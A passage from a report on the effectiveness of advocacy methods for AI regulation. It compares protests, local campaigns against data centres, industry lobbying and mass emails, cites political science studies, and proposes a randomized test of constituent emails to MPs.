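Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote shows that a large list of supporters may produce little contact with politicians. Its volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and it collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but candidates received only 10,315 emails, about one for every 22 pledges. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign had better results from an online form, which 1,152 local councillors signed in two months. The campaign could draw on activists and local branches built up over forty years, and on existing attention to the Gaza war.

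### Protest

A march can show politicians how many people care enough to give up a day. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news reports about a demonstration, varying how large, united, respectable and committed the protesters appeared. Size and unity mattered most. Politicians who saw a larger or more united protest thought the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act.

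The experiment measured politicians' stated intentions shortly after they watched a news report. It also guaranteed that they saw the protest, whereas most small marches never appear on television news.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the real-world political effects of the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009 against taxes and government spending. Rain kept some people at home, so the researchers compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. This meant attendance varied for a reason unrelated to local opinion.

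Where the weather was good, the movement was stronger afterwards and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester brought Republicans well over one extra vote. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

This is better causal evidence than any study in this report offers for posts or shares. But rain falls on whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties aren't independent comparisons, and the results are less certain than the number of counties suggests. The Tea Party also had hundreds of thousands of protesters, sympathetic television coverage and a major party ready to adopt its demands.

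AI campaigns have none of these yet. PauseAI's march in London in February 2026 was small for a British protest, and QuitGPT's rally drew only a few dozen people. Wouters and Walgrave's findings suggest that gatherings this small won't persuade many politicians by themselves. A small march can still give a local reporter a story or help volunteers get to know each other.

Organisers could draw more people to a march by inviting those angry about lost jobs, stolen artwork or electricity bills as well as those who fear extinction, but politicians might then be unable to tell what the crowd wants. A single demand that all these groups accept, such as independent testing before release, might make the message clearer without losing as many people.

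### Campaigns against data centres

Local opponents of data centres have won more binding decisions than any campaign on superintelligence. Their wins include Seattle's moratorium and most of the restrictive measures put to American voters in November 2026. Data Center Watch (2025), a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion worth of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals use the developers' announced values, and some projects might have stalled anyway because of costs or a shortage of power.

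In a local planning dispute, residents have a named site and a council that can refuse permission, and a few hundred of their votes can swing a local election. Online advocacy works well here because a neighbourhood Facebook group reaches the people who can attend the hearing.

It is much less clear that these victories make AI safer. Landes argues that the backlash gives lawmakers leverage over where companies build and what they pay in tax and for electricity, but doesn't create agreement on limits for the most advanced models. A company that can't build in one county can try another. If enough counties refused, computing power would cost more and development might slow a little, though companies would probably cut less profitable uses before they cut training.

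### Industry lobbying and access

AI companies meet ministers far more often than their critics do. lgonza and a co-author searched British government disclosures from October 2024 to the end of 2025 and found that ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department held 314 of the 530, nearly five a week. Google and its DeepMind unit had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

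The evaluators acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like because ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers. The records don't cover MPs' meetings or informal contact, so nobody can count how often companies lobbied the same people. A meeting about AI may also concern a new office or a hospital contract rather than regulation. Ministers sometimes use their access to ask about danger, as Burnham did with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in November.

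García Martínez quotes a count of 299 US federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. These lobbyists also cover tax, competition, privacy and many other issues, so only some of their work concerns AI safety.

Money helps people get meetings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. The researchers randomly chose whether the request described those members as donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the members as donors. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any decisions.

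Spending more doesn't guarantee success either. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources often failed to get what it wanted, mainly because policy usually stayed the same. This finding is not very encouraging for people who want AI regulation, because if policy stays the same, most AI questions will still have no binding rules.

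ControlAI's approach partly avoids this imbalance. Ministers have little time for small organisations, but AI companies don't visit most backbenchers every week. An MP's office may have only two to five staff, so a campaign can become their main source on the subject. However, although backbenchers can ask questions and introduce bills, they can't pass laws the government opposes unless many of its own MPs rebel.

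### How online activity supports the other methods

The methods differ in what they cost, whom they reach and how well researchers have tested them.

| Method | Cost | Reach | Best evidence | Outcome on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and shares | Seconds or minutes each | Up to millions of people, few of them decision-makers | Facebook voting experiment; time-series studies of politicians' tweets | More attention; no decision traced to posts alone |
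| Mass emails | 1–5 minutes each, plus building a list | Every legislator, usually through staff | Field experiments in US states; the Big Ask as a case history | 5 to 10 of ControlAI's 125 signatures |
| Briefings | About 65–100 staff hours per signature | A few hundred politicians | ControlAI's records, without a control group | Most of the 125 signatures, an amendment and a bill; no law |
| Protest | Hours or a day per person, plus organising | Mostly people who see news coverage | Tea Party rainfall study; experiment with Belgian politicians | Some publicity |
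| Local data-centre campaigns | Months of residents' time | One town or site | Votes and council decisions | Binding local limits on building, not on AI models |
| Industry lobbying | Permanent staff and hired firms | Ministers, legislators and officials | Meeting records; experiment on donors' access | Frequent access; its effect on policy is hard to isolate |
| Campaign money | Tens of millions of dollars | Voters in chosen races | Field experiments on campaign contact | Some candidates elected; no federal limit on AI |

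Online activity often supplies what the other methods need, so it would be a mistake to choose one row and ignore the rest. Marches need people, and PauseAI recruits volunteers through its website. Local campaigns use social media to tell residents about hearings. A group can ask its email list for donations to pay for staff, and even the tiny donation rates in the Darfur study could be useful if the list is large.

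Briefings may benefit most from online activity. An MP who has had thirty letters from constituents about superintelligence has a reason to accept a meeting, and the briefer can then answer the questions in the letters. García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask what he could do, since he could go home "very aware" and still not know. A briefer can suggest a bill to support or a question to put to a minister, which a viral post usually can't do because it has to suit readers in every constituency and country.

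Briefings can also support online activity. After a briefing, an MP may give a speech that campaigners can clip and share, and constituents can then thank the MP or ask the MP's colleagues to do the same.

ControlAI could measure how much emails from constituents help it get briefings with MPs. About 600 MPs have not signed its statement. It could randomly pick half of them, ask subscribers in those constituencies to write, and request a meeting with all 600 a week later. If 10% of MPs normally accept and the emails raised that to 18%, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. Staff would be sending most of the meeting requests anyway, so the test would add little work beyond recording who replied.
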